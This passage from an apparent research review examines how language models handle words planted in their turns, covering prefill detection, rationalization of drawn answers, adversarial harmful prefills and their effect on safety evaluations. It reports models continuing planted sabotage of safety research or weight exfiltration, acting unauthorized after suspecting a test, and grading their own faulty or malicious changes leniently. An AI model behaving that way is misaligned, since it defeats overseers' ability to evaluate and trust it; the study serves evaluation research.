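Telling a model that it chose an answer is therefore usually not enough to make it defend that answer, at least when the conversation shows that it chose a different one. Even when models did defend the rejected answer, the reason may not have been that it was presented as their own choice. The user's question implies that there is a case for the rejected answer, and a model may supply one out of deference. The high rate at which models give in under pressure shows how strong deference can be, even when the user correctly identifies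 the model's choice. To help separate these two explanations, researchers could tell the model that someone else had preferred the rejected answer and then ask for the same argument.

### Sticking with an answer labeled as one's own

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied who an answer was attributed to. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and asked it to choose the correct latitude of a city from two options. A second prompt then offered advice from another model and a chance to change the answer. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its stated accuracy and whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no opinion. In some conditions the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

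Gemma changed its first answer less often when it could see that answer. Psychologists call this kind of attachment to an earlier decision choice-supportive bias. The researchers then repeated the experiment but told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first, averaged over the kinds of advice.

| Who supposedly gave the first answer | Answer hidden | Answer visible |
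|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing the answer reduced changes by 19.4 percentage points when the prompt credited it to Gemma. When the prompt credited it to another model, changes rose by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The difference of about 21 points roughly estimates the effect of the ownership label.

This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that ownership can affect a model's behavior. The bias is also hard to justify as a sensible use of evidence, because Gemma's own answer contains nothing it could not work out again from the question. Another model's answer could be more informative, since it is a second opinion, yet Gemma gave it no extra weight. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it.

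They also tested two simpler explanations. One was that Gemma was copying its first answer without rereading the question. To check, they had the model say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was not just copying. Even so, it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials. The fictional adviser may explain some of these cases, because the figure combines trials with different advice.

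When the researchers invented cities and put all of their latitudes in the prompt, Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of trials if it could see that answer and 33.2% if it could not. Gemma didn't need any knowledge from training in this test, so the result counts against the other explanation, that models favor information in the prompt over what they learned in training.

Ownership gave the first answer only limited protection against disagreement. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with what probability theory would recommend. If a model has confidence $c$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, its confidence should become

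$$c' = \frac{(1-a)\,c}{(1-a)\,c + a\,(1-c)}$$

A model that is 80% confident should drop to about 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it to about 37%, low enough to make it switch. The same model can therefore stick to its own answer and still give too much weight to criticism, which fits Wu's finding that models often gave up their choices under pressure.

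GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones, so the basic bias is not specific to Gemma. Because the models in these experiments gave only a final choice, without a justification, the results show that an ownership label can make a model keep an answer but don't show that it makes the model invent reasons for one.

### Explaining a choice that never happened

Wu's models and Gemma had made a real choice at the start. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested what happens when a model has made no earlier choice. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Software wrote that reply for them, and Shkolnikov later asked each model which option it had chosen.

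A person playing this game would have an option in mind. The models could not have made a choice that differed from one run to the next, because every run contained exactly the same text up to the question. A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text it has processed, so that state, $h$, was also the same. Yet the answers were spread across the ten options. The differences arose only when the software drew the answer from

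$$P(N \mid h, \text{question})$$

where $N$ is the number of the option. The model may favor some options over others, but that tendency is the same in every run and is not a secret choice made in any one of them. Asked at several points in one game, a model could answer 3, then 7, then 1, then 8. When the prompt instead stated that its secret choice was option 8, it answered 8 each time.

Once a randomly drawn answer was in the conversation, the model treated it as its own earlier choice. Shkolnikov continued the conversation in separate branches, and the model's later preference matched the drawn option in about 99% of them. Its explanations also matched the draw. If one run produced a 3 and another a 7, the model would explain why it had chosen 3 in the first and 7 in the second, although nothing in the model differed between the two runs before the draw.

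In a control, the prompt gave the models both a secret choice and a reason for it (option 8 was even-numbered). The models' explanations repeated that reason. So they could report a reason that was already in the conversation, but they still produced one when there was none.

The wording of the request probably encouraged this. Shkolnikov required a one-sentence explanation that began by naming the chosen option, which is a small answer-first format. The scoring checked which option the sentence named, not whether the reason was good. But the case for rationalization does not depend on that score. Because the runs were identical before the draw, no reason could have caused the model to pick 3 in one and 7 in the other. A stated reason could still describe a general tendency. If a model favors even numbers, "because it is even" may help explain why 8 comes up more often than 7, but it cannot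 explain why 8 came up instead of 4.

When the prompt stated the secret choice instead of having the models make it, the models still gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability in their later answers. A model therefore does not need to have made a choice to treat it as its own. But the conversation presented the choice as the model's whether the model or the prompt had supplied it, so the experiment does not show whether that label was necessary. Kumaran and colleagues' method could test this. An experimenter would credit the same option to another player, ask the model to explain the choice, and compare its reasons with those it gives for a choice labeled as its own.

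## Whether models recognize words put in their mouths

A prefill presents a verdict as the model's own, much as the conversation did with the choices in Shkolnikov's experiment. A model that noticed this might abandon the verdict or tell the reader where it came from. Researchers measure these two responses separately because either can occur without the other.

A model detects a prefill when it reports that earlier text in its turn was not its own, and resists when it departs from the prefilled position, whether or not it comments on the text. Suppose a model that usually favors indie games is given an answer that opens with praise of blockbusters. If it finishes the case for blockbusters but, when asked, reports that someone else wrote the opening, it has detected the prefill without resisting it. If it switches to indie games halfway through but later claims that it wrote every word, it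 has resisted the prefill without detecting it. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would wrongly conclude that the model had noticed the prefill only in the second case.

### A test with harmless preferences

Harmful prefills are a poor test of whether a model recognizes inserted words, because the model may reject the content without noticing that it didn't write it. Wang and colleagues therefore used everyday choices, such as tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept a question only if the model picked the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences. Eight models both accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

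In the main version, the researchers planted text that the tested model had written in response to a separate request to argue for a given option. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its visible answer, or in a fabricated earlier turn. The text argued against the model's usual choice in some trials and for it in others. The trials that supported the usual choice served as a control. Since the text was planted in both cases, a model that flagged it only when it disagreed would be reacting to the opinion rather than the source.

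After each response, the researchers asked the model whether any of its earlier content had come from someone else. It had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of planted text flagged} + \text{share of genuine text accepted}\big)$$

Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% because it flagged about 35% of the planted reasoning that opposed its preference and never flagged its own untouched responses. A model that always answers "me", claiming every text as its own, would score 50%. GPT-5 scored resistance by judging each response's final position, and a response that hedged away from the planted option also counted as resisting.

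The table shows how often Opus 4.5 detected text that opposed its preference, and how often it did only one of the two things.

| Where the text was planted | Detected | Detected but did not resist | Resisted but did not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | about 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Fabricated earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus resisted 48.6% of the planted reasoning, and in about half of those cases it later said that all the text was its own. By contrast, when Opus flagged an answer that had been started for it, it had usually gone along with it first. Across all eight models, how accurately a model detected prefills was almost uncorrelated with how well it resisted them (0.08).

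Detection also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the opposing planted reasoning, far more than Opus, while DeepSeek V3 and three other models flagged almost nothing. These comparisons are rough because each model answered a different set of questions.

### What gives a prefill away

To separate the effect of style from that of opinion, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the planted text while keeping its arguments. For Opus 4.5, this multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, enough to raise a detection rate of 20% to about 54%. Changing the text from agreeing with Opus to disagreeing multiplied those odds by only 1.7. Disagreement multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while rephrasing had little or no effect on them. Style also affected detection more than opinion did in the other two Claude models tested. In Gemini 3 Flash, disagreement affected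 detection but rephrasing did not.

The strong link between disagreement and resistance is partly built into the measure. A model that ignored the planted text and always gave its usual answer would resist every prefill that opposed that answer and none that agreed with it. A model therefore needs only a strong enough preference to resist a prefill, and doesn't have to recognize that the text was planted. In a further test that supports this explanation, the researchers brought back questions on which Opus had been less consistent. Opus resisted less often, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

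Some models that otherwise detected almost no prefills did detect them when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of prefills rewritten in capital letters and 96% of those rewritten in cutesy internet baby talk. DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5% of the baby talk prefills. Such openings may also lead a model to play a role, so these rates are not directly comparable with the main results.

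When Opus could reason before answering, it detected 95% of the planted reasoning, so the 35% in the main test is a lower bound on what it could detect. But the higher figure may depend on how the researchers planted the text. Opus does not accept prefills in its native hidden reasoning, so they put the text in a visible block labeled as thinking. In 97% of the cases where Opus detected planted reasoning, it pointed to something odd about the structure, usually the visible label, which it rarely writes when answering casual questions. Text planted in its native reasoning would not have this label.

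When Opus explained why the start of an answer didn't seem to be its own, it mostly cited an unfamiliar voice or claims to experiences it doesn't have, such as enjoying chewy candy. For fabricated earlier turns, half of its explanations cited a contradiction between the earlier turn and its later answer. Opus had this evidence only because it had already departed from the planted position. These are Opus's stated reasons and may not be the cues it actually used.

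When Opus resisted the planted conclusion, it usually treated the planted text as its own first thought. In about 63% of these responses it reconsidered with a word such as "actually", and in 40% it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the change (a response could count in more than one category). After one fabricated turn favoring open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and made up a motive for the planted answer: "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially."

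Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about goals such as gaining power. Opus's resistance to planted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting such reasoning fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. In one case, Opus was given a fabricated turn with the verdict that waking a niece for school was wrong. Opus reversed the verdict and said that its first response had been overthinking. Almost none of the responses that resisted the planted text attributed it to anyone else, so a model can reject objectionable text while still treating it as its own.

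Warning Opus that its turn might contain planted text raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. It also made Opus somewhat too suspicious of untouched earlier turns, raising the share of responses that departed from the earlier position from 1% to 12%.

### When nobody asks

All of these detection rates come from asking the model directly. Wang and colleagues separately tested whether models point out a replaced turn without being asked. They took 198 conversations from public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with text from another model. They used several kinds of replacement and included some untouched controls, which gave 2,772 items for each of 14 models.

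Each model rated how likely it was that a given turn had come from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model in the test, did best, with an AUC of 0.80. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.36, worse than guessing, because it found the replaced turns less suspicious than the originals. Since the tested models had not written the original turns either, this measures whether they can spot a turn that doesn't fit with its neighbors, not whether they recognize their own writing. It is easier to control than a test of self-recognition.

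When the user only asked the models to continue, they mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced a turn with an apology for not knowing about a software tool called LangChain. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100%. When told to continue, it carried on with the original subject without mentioning the apology. A model's failure to mention a prefill is therefore weak evidence that it didn't notice the prefill, or that it wouldn't notice if asked.

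### Disowning a harmful reply

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) studied models that had already given a harmful reply after a prefill. It tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. Each model answered once normally and once after a prefilled opening that implied it would comply. The researchers then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A small classifier sorted the replies by whether the model said it had intended the earlier response or disowned it.

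On requests where the prefill changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled responses as intended. That figure alone can't show how well they recognized the prefills, because a model that disowns everything would score zero. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared the two conditions. If a model claims a share $q_{\text{ordinary}}$ of its ordinary responses as intended and a share $q_{\text{prefilled}}$ of its prefilled ones, its recognition gap is the difference between them:

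$$q_{\text{ordinary}} - q_{\text{prefilled}}$$

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, claiming about 86.8% of its ordinary responses as intended and 12.7% of its prefilled ones, a difference of 74.1 percentage points. Qwen3-4B rarely claimed a harmful response as intended, but it denied intending its ordinary responses about as often, so its gap was negligible or negative. No model with 3 or 4 billion parameters had a clear positive gap.

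A model can show a large gap without recognizing the prefill. On the requests in this analysis, one response was typically a refusal and the other was harmful, so a model could produce a gap just by rejecting the harmful one. To check, Nguyen and colleagues also tried harmless prefills unrelated to the request. The gap then almost vanished for the Qwen models, which suggests that they had been reacting to harm. The Gemma models' gap was at least as large as before, so they could disown a prefill that wasn't harmful. However, an opening on the wrong subject is easy to recognize as a mistake even when it is harmless.

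The models' explanations also suggest disapproval in many cases. Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify 6,767 replies in which a model disowned a prefilled response. The table gives the most common reasons as percentages of each model family's replies.

| Stated reason | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| It violated policy or guidelines | 51.1 | 13.5 | 8.3 |
| Safety protocols failed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 53.1 |
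| There was no intent to say it | 27.1 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| It was only hypothetical | 10.9 | 23.7 | 2.7 |
| The phrasing was poor | 3.0 | 2.2 | 19.0 |

The true explanation was that someone else had written the opening. None of the researchers' categories covered this, and only 0.4% of the replies fell outside the categories. Gemma's usual explanation, that its safety protocols had failed, describes a real weakness but omits the person who exploited it. The question may have encouraged such answers because it offered only intention and accident as explanations.

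A second question, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", gave very different results. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. Qwen3-14B could therefore call a response unintended and still answer that no one had tampered with it, which does not count as detection as defined above. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did somewhat better, with gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points.

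### Removing the refusal direction

If models disown harmful responses because they disapprove of them, the mechanism behind refusals may also produce the disavowals. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and whose removal largely stops the model from refusing. Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be a vector of length one in that direction. For every weight matrix $W$ that adds to the model's main stream of activations, the researchers substituted

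$$W' = W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}W$$

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. After the change, these matrices can no longer write in that direction, but their output in all perpendicular directions stays the same.

The researchers made this edit to six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The recognition gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in every model, and Qwen3-14B's fell by 73.9 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 2.1 points, so the edit hadn't simply broken the models.

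Removing a random direction instead also closed part of the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it did about as much as removing the refusal direction. The difference was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap stayed at an average of 17.6 points after removing a random direction but fell to 2.4 after removing the refusal direction. The refusal mechanism therefore seems to contribute to the disavowals, but in some models unrelated changes also reduce the gap.

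The gap also closed in different ways across models. Four models began to claim more of the harmful responses, as expected if they had stopped disapproving of them. Qwen3-32B mainly claimed fewer of its ordinary responses, and Gemma-3-12B claimed fewer of both kinds. Neither pattern looks like a loss of the ability to recognize prefills. A model that no longer refuses may also give similar responses with and without a prefill, which would narrow the gap regardless of whether the model could recognize prefills.

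### Checking a word against an earlier plan

The test of asking a model whether it meant to say something comes from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled a harmless, unrelated word, such as "bread", as their answer. When he then asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident.

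A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. It could also consult what it had already computed while first reading the sentence, including its prediction of its own next word. To find out whether such earlier states matter, Lindsey changed them and left the text alone. He first needed a pattern of activations for the concept of bread. He recorded the model's activations $\mathbf{a}_w$ just before it answered a request to talk about a word $w$, then subtracted the average for 100 other words:

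$$\mathbf{v}_w = \mathbf{a}_w - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100}\mathbf{a}_b$$

Lindsey then added a multiple of $\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}$ to the activations at the positions of the sentence, before the prefilled word. He calls this concept injection.

With the matching concept in place, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant the word, even though the text of the conversation was identical. It also invented a post-hoc rationalization for why the word had come to mind. In one published example the explanation was plausible and the model stood by it, but in the "bread" example it was so strange that the model retracted it.

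Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the concept after the prefill, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. This makes it unlikely that the injection just made the model more agreeable or more inclined to talk about bread. The model could also still repeat the sentence accurately, so the injection had not overwritten the text. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the older Claude models showed smaller ones.

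The results suggest that the model compares the word in its turn with what it had been inclined to say, but they don't show exactly what information it uses. Injecting the concept of bread could make the model interpret the sentence as being about bread, even if it can still repeat the sentence. "Bread" would then be a sensible answer to the misinterpreted sentence, and a stored intention wouldn't be needed to explain the results.

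G. and Lindsey later found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct makes a similar comparison, using real plans instead of injected concepts. They hid prefills from the model by giving it a matching plan, and they also made it report prefills that didn't exist. In the second case, they let the model choose a food freely, then replaced its stored states for the user's message with those from a request about haggis. The plan no longer matched the model's answer, and the model said that someone had prefilled it. They produced these false reports in all eight subjects they tried, though the best moment to make the swap varied.

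The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make this comparison only when it reports on a prefill. If other models work the same way, that would help explain why Wang and colleagues so rarely saw models flag prefills unprompted.

Models also react to text they didn't write without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of five large models' next-token predictions and found that each model was more certain when reading its own responses than when reading those of the other four. This effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. The effect depends partly on the internal signal that tracks how surprising each token is. But when the researchers applied only the part of their swap that involved surprise and entropy, the model's answer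 about the prefill didn't change. Applying the rest changed the answer as much as the full swap did. So a model can become less certain after a prefill without using that uncertainty to report the prefill.

### Introspection or a sense that something is off

Lindsey describes the prefill experiment as evidence of introspection, meaning that models can access and report on their own internal states. In another experiment, he told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, and the standard Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Most of the criticism concerns this experiment, but it is also relevant to the prefill experiment.

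Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass such a test by noticing that something is unusual, without representing its own states as such. They compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large. To separate the two possibilities, they added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

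Other replications found that the results depend heavily on the prompt. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) still found some evidence of introspection after controlling for a bias toward answering yes. According to Singh and colleagues, it argues that models can tell that something happened but not which concept was involved. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to the prefill experiment because it stopped injecting the concept before asking about it, leaving only a trace in the stored states. An open model showed almost no reaction by default. After reading a document about how it might access such states, it reported 39.9% of the injections and falsely reported one in 0.8% of the other trials.

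The prefill experiments are less vulnerable to the simplest version of this objection, that any internal disturbance makes models more likely to disown a word. Injecting a concept that matched the prefilled word made models disown the word less often. But a model could produce this result just by measuring how well the word fits its earlier states, without representing that it had intended to say the word. Lindsey himself says that his experiments do not directly demonstrate such representations.

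A measure of how well a prefill fits what a model was likely to say might be enough to predict whether the model will notice it. But the measure has a limit that better introspection would not remove, because the model's earlier states can indicate what it was likely to say but not whether it said it. If an experimenter plants words the model would probably have chosen anyway, the model has little to detect. Wang and colleagues came close to this situation by having the tested models write the planted text themselves, imitating five examples of their own ordinary answers. Detection of planted reasoning fell from 34% to 6% for Opus 4.5 and from 89% to 4% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 no longer detected any fabricated turns or any answers begun for it.

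## What imposed openings do to safety evaluations

Many safety tests insert words or actions into a model's turn and rely on the model to treat them as its own. The model may behave better than it would after its own mistakes if it detects that it didn't write the text, or look worse than it is if it simply stays consistent with the text.

### Why evaluators plant text

Some misconduct is too rare to study by waiting for it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes similar testing by an external partner. Mythos Preview never sabotaged research unprompted, but when the partner placed it partway through small-scale sabotage, it actively continued in 7% of cases, compared with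 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The zero result doesn't show whether a model would never sabotage research or just rarely gets the chance, but the second test at least shows a difference between models.

Planted text also lets evaluators give every model the same history. *DelusionEval* (2026) replays conversations from people who reported psychological harm related to their chatbot use, such as delusional thinking. The tested model receives the original conversation up to a user message and writes the next reply. A judge scores that reply, and the test then discards it and returns to the original conversation. This makes models easier to compare, but each one responds to a history it didn't write.

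### A continuation evaluation, step by step

A continuation evaluation places a model partway through a prewritten course of action and checks whether the model continues it. Wang and colleagues built one from 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things like copying a model's weights without permission or accessing data they shouldn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they looked realistic. The pipeline revised each transcript until it passed, adding details such as tool errors and recoveries.

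The researchers then picked a message showing misconduct in the last quarter of each transcript and cut the transcript just before it. They gave the tested model the remaining transcript, with the agent's earlier messages in the model's own turns, and the same tools. The model wrote one continuation, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded only that text on whether it continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

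GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the earlier misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Far fewer responses acknowledged the misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%, and most models did so less than 10% of the time. A model can therefore return to its legitimate task without telling the user what supposedly happened before.

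A well-behaved model should stop, but Wang and colleagues list other possible explanations for newer models' better scores. The models may have become better at recognizing misconduct, detecting prefills, or noticing that they are being tested. The researchers doubt that recognizing misconduct explains all of the improvement, because some small new models beat larger, older ones. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which avoided continuing in about 76% of cases. This is weak evidence, since newer training could also make a small model better at recognizing misconduct.

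Continuing is also ambiguous, because it may show that the model is willing to cause harm, or it may show the same tendency to build on earlier text that makes models defend wrong answers. Wang and colleagues point to an earlier Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 generally continued an escape attempt once it believed it had started one. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. That explanation doesn't make the behavior safe, but it suggests a different remedy than for a model whose goal is to escape.

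A simple calculation shows how much detection could matter. Let $d$ be the share of transcripts that the model recognizes as planted, $c_a$ the rate at which it continues when it is aware of this, and $c_u$ the rate when it is unaware. The evaluator observes

$$c = d\,c_a + (1-d)\,c_u$$

Evaluators want to measure something closer to $c_u$, the continuation rate on transcripts the model doesn't recognize as planted, because a model in the middle of its own misconduct would have no planted text to recognize. Suppose the observed continuation rate across all transcripts is 6% and the model recognizes 88% of them. If recognition doesn't change the model's behavior, $c_u$ is also 6%. But if the model always stops when it recognizes planted text, $c_u$ is 0.06/0.12, or 50%. If the model recognizes only 10% of the transcripts, the same calculation gives at most about 6.7%.

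Recognition could also make a model more willing to continue, which would put $c_u$ below the observed rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes cases where an early version seemed to think its environment was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. Anthropic inferred this apparent belief using a tool that translates internal activations into ordinary language, so the finding is evidence of what the model represented but doesn't directly show its motives.

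### Disowning the transcript

After a model continued each transcript, Wang and colleagues asked it whether it had produced the earlier messages or someone had inserted them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered that they had been inserted in 88% of the misaligned transcripts, and GPT-5.2 also often gave this answer.

This doesn't mean that Opus recognized 88% of them, because it might have disowned misconduct no matter who wrote it. To find the false-positive rate, the researchers would have needed transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus had really written, which are hard to obtain. Opus never disowned its own unaltered answers in the harmless preference tests, but that result may not hold for misconduct. In a set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every transcript, including most of the successful ones it had written itself.

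The model was asked who wrote the earlier messages only after it had continued or stopped. A model that had just rejected the earlier actions might deny writing those messages to stay consistent with that response, even if it hadn't previously suspected that someone else wrote them.

Wang and colleagues next used harmless transcripts, which let them include each model's own work. Six models produced 17,835 transcripts of coding tasks, other agent tasks, and everyday chats. The researchers asked the models which transcripts were theirs. For Claude models, they left out transcripts by other Claude models, which might be nearly indistinguishable from the model's own. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for one wording of the question, where chance is 50.

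| Model | Coding tasks | Other agent tasks | Everyday chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9 | 52.6 | 49.5 |

Opus 4.5 detected prefills well only on coding tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so only on the other two kinds of task. The wording of the question mattered about as much as the task. When the question explained how prefills work and what signs to look for, Opus 4.6's accuracy on coding tasks rose from 54.3% to 86.3%. When the question didn't mention inserted text, Opus 4.5's accuracy on the same tasks fell from 80.0% to 53.7%. An evaluator who tries one wording on one kind of task could easily conclude that a model can't detect prefills when it can.

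Some of the right answers also came from cues that have little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own when the solution had worked. Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." This success bias could inflate the apparent detection of misconduct, since a model that takes credit for good work may also disown bad work, regardless of who produced it.

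Another cue came from the testing software. When Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, reloaded transcripts by GPT-5.2, it sometimes added a tag with a coded message identifier to the assistant's turns. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested model could read it. Opus 4.5 cited such a tag as evidence that a transcript wasn't its own, saying that it wouldn't put hidden tracking data in its responses.

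Removing the tags changed how often Opus attributed the chats to one source or the other by 24 percentage points. On coding tasks, the rate moved 8.5 points in the opposite direction, but this could be chance, since each condition had only 47 transcripts. On the other agent tasks, it moved by less than 3 points. The tags therefore explain some of the results but not Opus's general ability to recognize foreign text.

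### What developers report

Wang and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues later developed a similar continuation test for sabotage of AI safety research. In a sabotage test run by Anthropic's external partner, an earlier version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later version in 7%. Anthropic called the model's greater susceptibility to this kind of prefilled output disappointing but considered it a fairly narrow weakness.

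The card also cautions that the test isn't a direct proxy for behavior in actual use, because a model would first have to start sabotaging research on its own. This is a good reason not to read 7% as a real-world sabotage rate. The test can still show whether a model would report and repair sabotage it found in its context.

Models may also be aware that they are being tested. Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.2% of the continuation trials. But when the partner asked models to tell real deployment data from tasks reproduced with the same transcript-generating method, Mythos Preview was right 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time. These figures concern whether models recognize that a situation isn't real, not whether they notice that someone else wrote their earlier turns. A model could notice one without the other, so a low rate of comments about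 testing doesn't rule out prefill detection.

Anthropic also scores "full-turn prefill susceptibility" in its automated audits, in which one model investigates another in simulated scenarios. The score measures concerning behavior after the investigator inserts complete harmful turns written as if the tested model had produced them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 but less susceptible than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic had reported a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

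These scores combine several effects. A model could become less susceptible because it has better values or because it detects inserted turns more easily. Some audits of Mythos 5.1 also planted text in its private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. Outside researchers have lost one way to check such results, because Anthropic does not generally let external users begin an answer for Opus 4.6 or newer models to complete, though they can still insert complete earlier turns.

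### Judging an action in one's own turn

Evaluators also use models as graders, and a grader's judgment can depend on where an action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and emails. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in a single turn. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favorably when the action appears to be its own.

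The researchers could check the ratings of code changes by running tests. In the baseline, the ratings separated working changes from faulty ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). The AUC fell to 0.92 when models rated their own change from the previous turn and to 0.89 when they rated it in the turn in which they wrote it. The models mainly erred by rating faulty code too favorably. In another test, models had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code they were working on. In one setting, the bias made them five times as likely to approve the resulting change.

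Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak was its own action. Ratings also reversed in the other direction, but five to ten times less often.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written an action usually changed average ratings by less than half a point out of 10. Kumaran and colleagues found a large effect from such a label, but in a small model deciding whether to keep an answer, not rating an action. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 are closer to those of Khullar and colleagues. When asked to grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior, the model was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient if told that Claude had written them. This result is reassuring about labels, but the test didn't cover behavior in the grader's own turn.

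In the coding tests, the bias largely depended on the model having written the code itself. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's code in the grader's turn, the bias often disappeared, and Claude Sonnet 4's AUC was 0.99. Planted text can therefore make a grader look more reliable than it is when judging its own work. This isn't true of every task, since models also underrated the risk of some computer-use actions they hadn't taken.

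The same problem may affect continuation evaluations. If models are more lenient toward actions they took themselves, they may also be more willing to continue them, and a test with planted actions would underestimate the risk. This is a hypothesis, because Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, not continued misconduct. Their tests were also short and fairly simple, so the bias could be larger or smaller in long tasks.

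A simple remedy for graders is to move the action into a new conversation and have the model judge it there. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

### What a justification says about motives

Suppose an evaluator begins a model's response with a decision to disable a monitoring system, and the model continues by explaining that the system was slowing down the work. The model didn't make that decision, so the explanation shows only that it will give a reason for disabling the system and that it treats speed as an acceptable reason to give.

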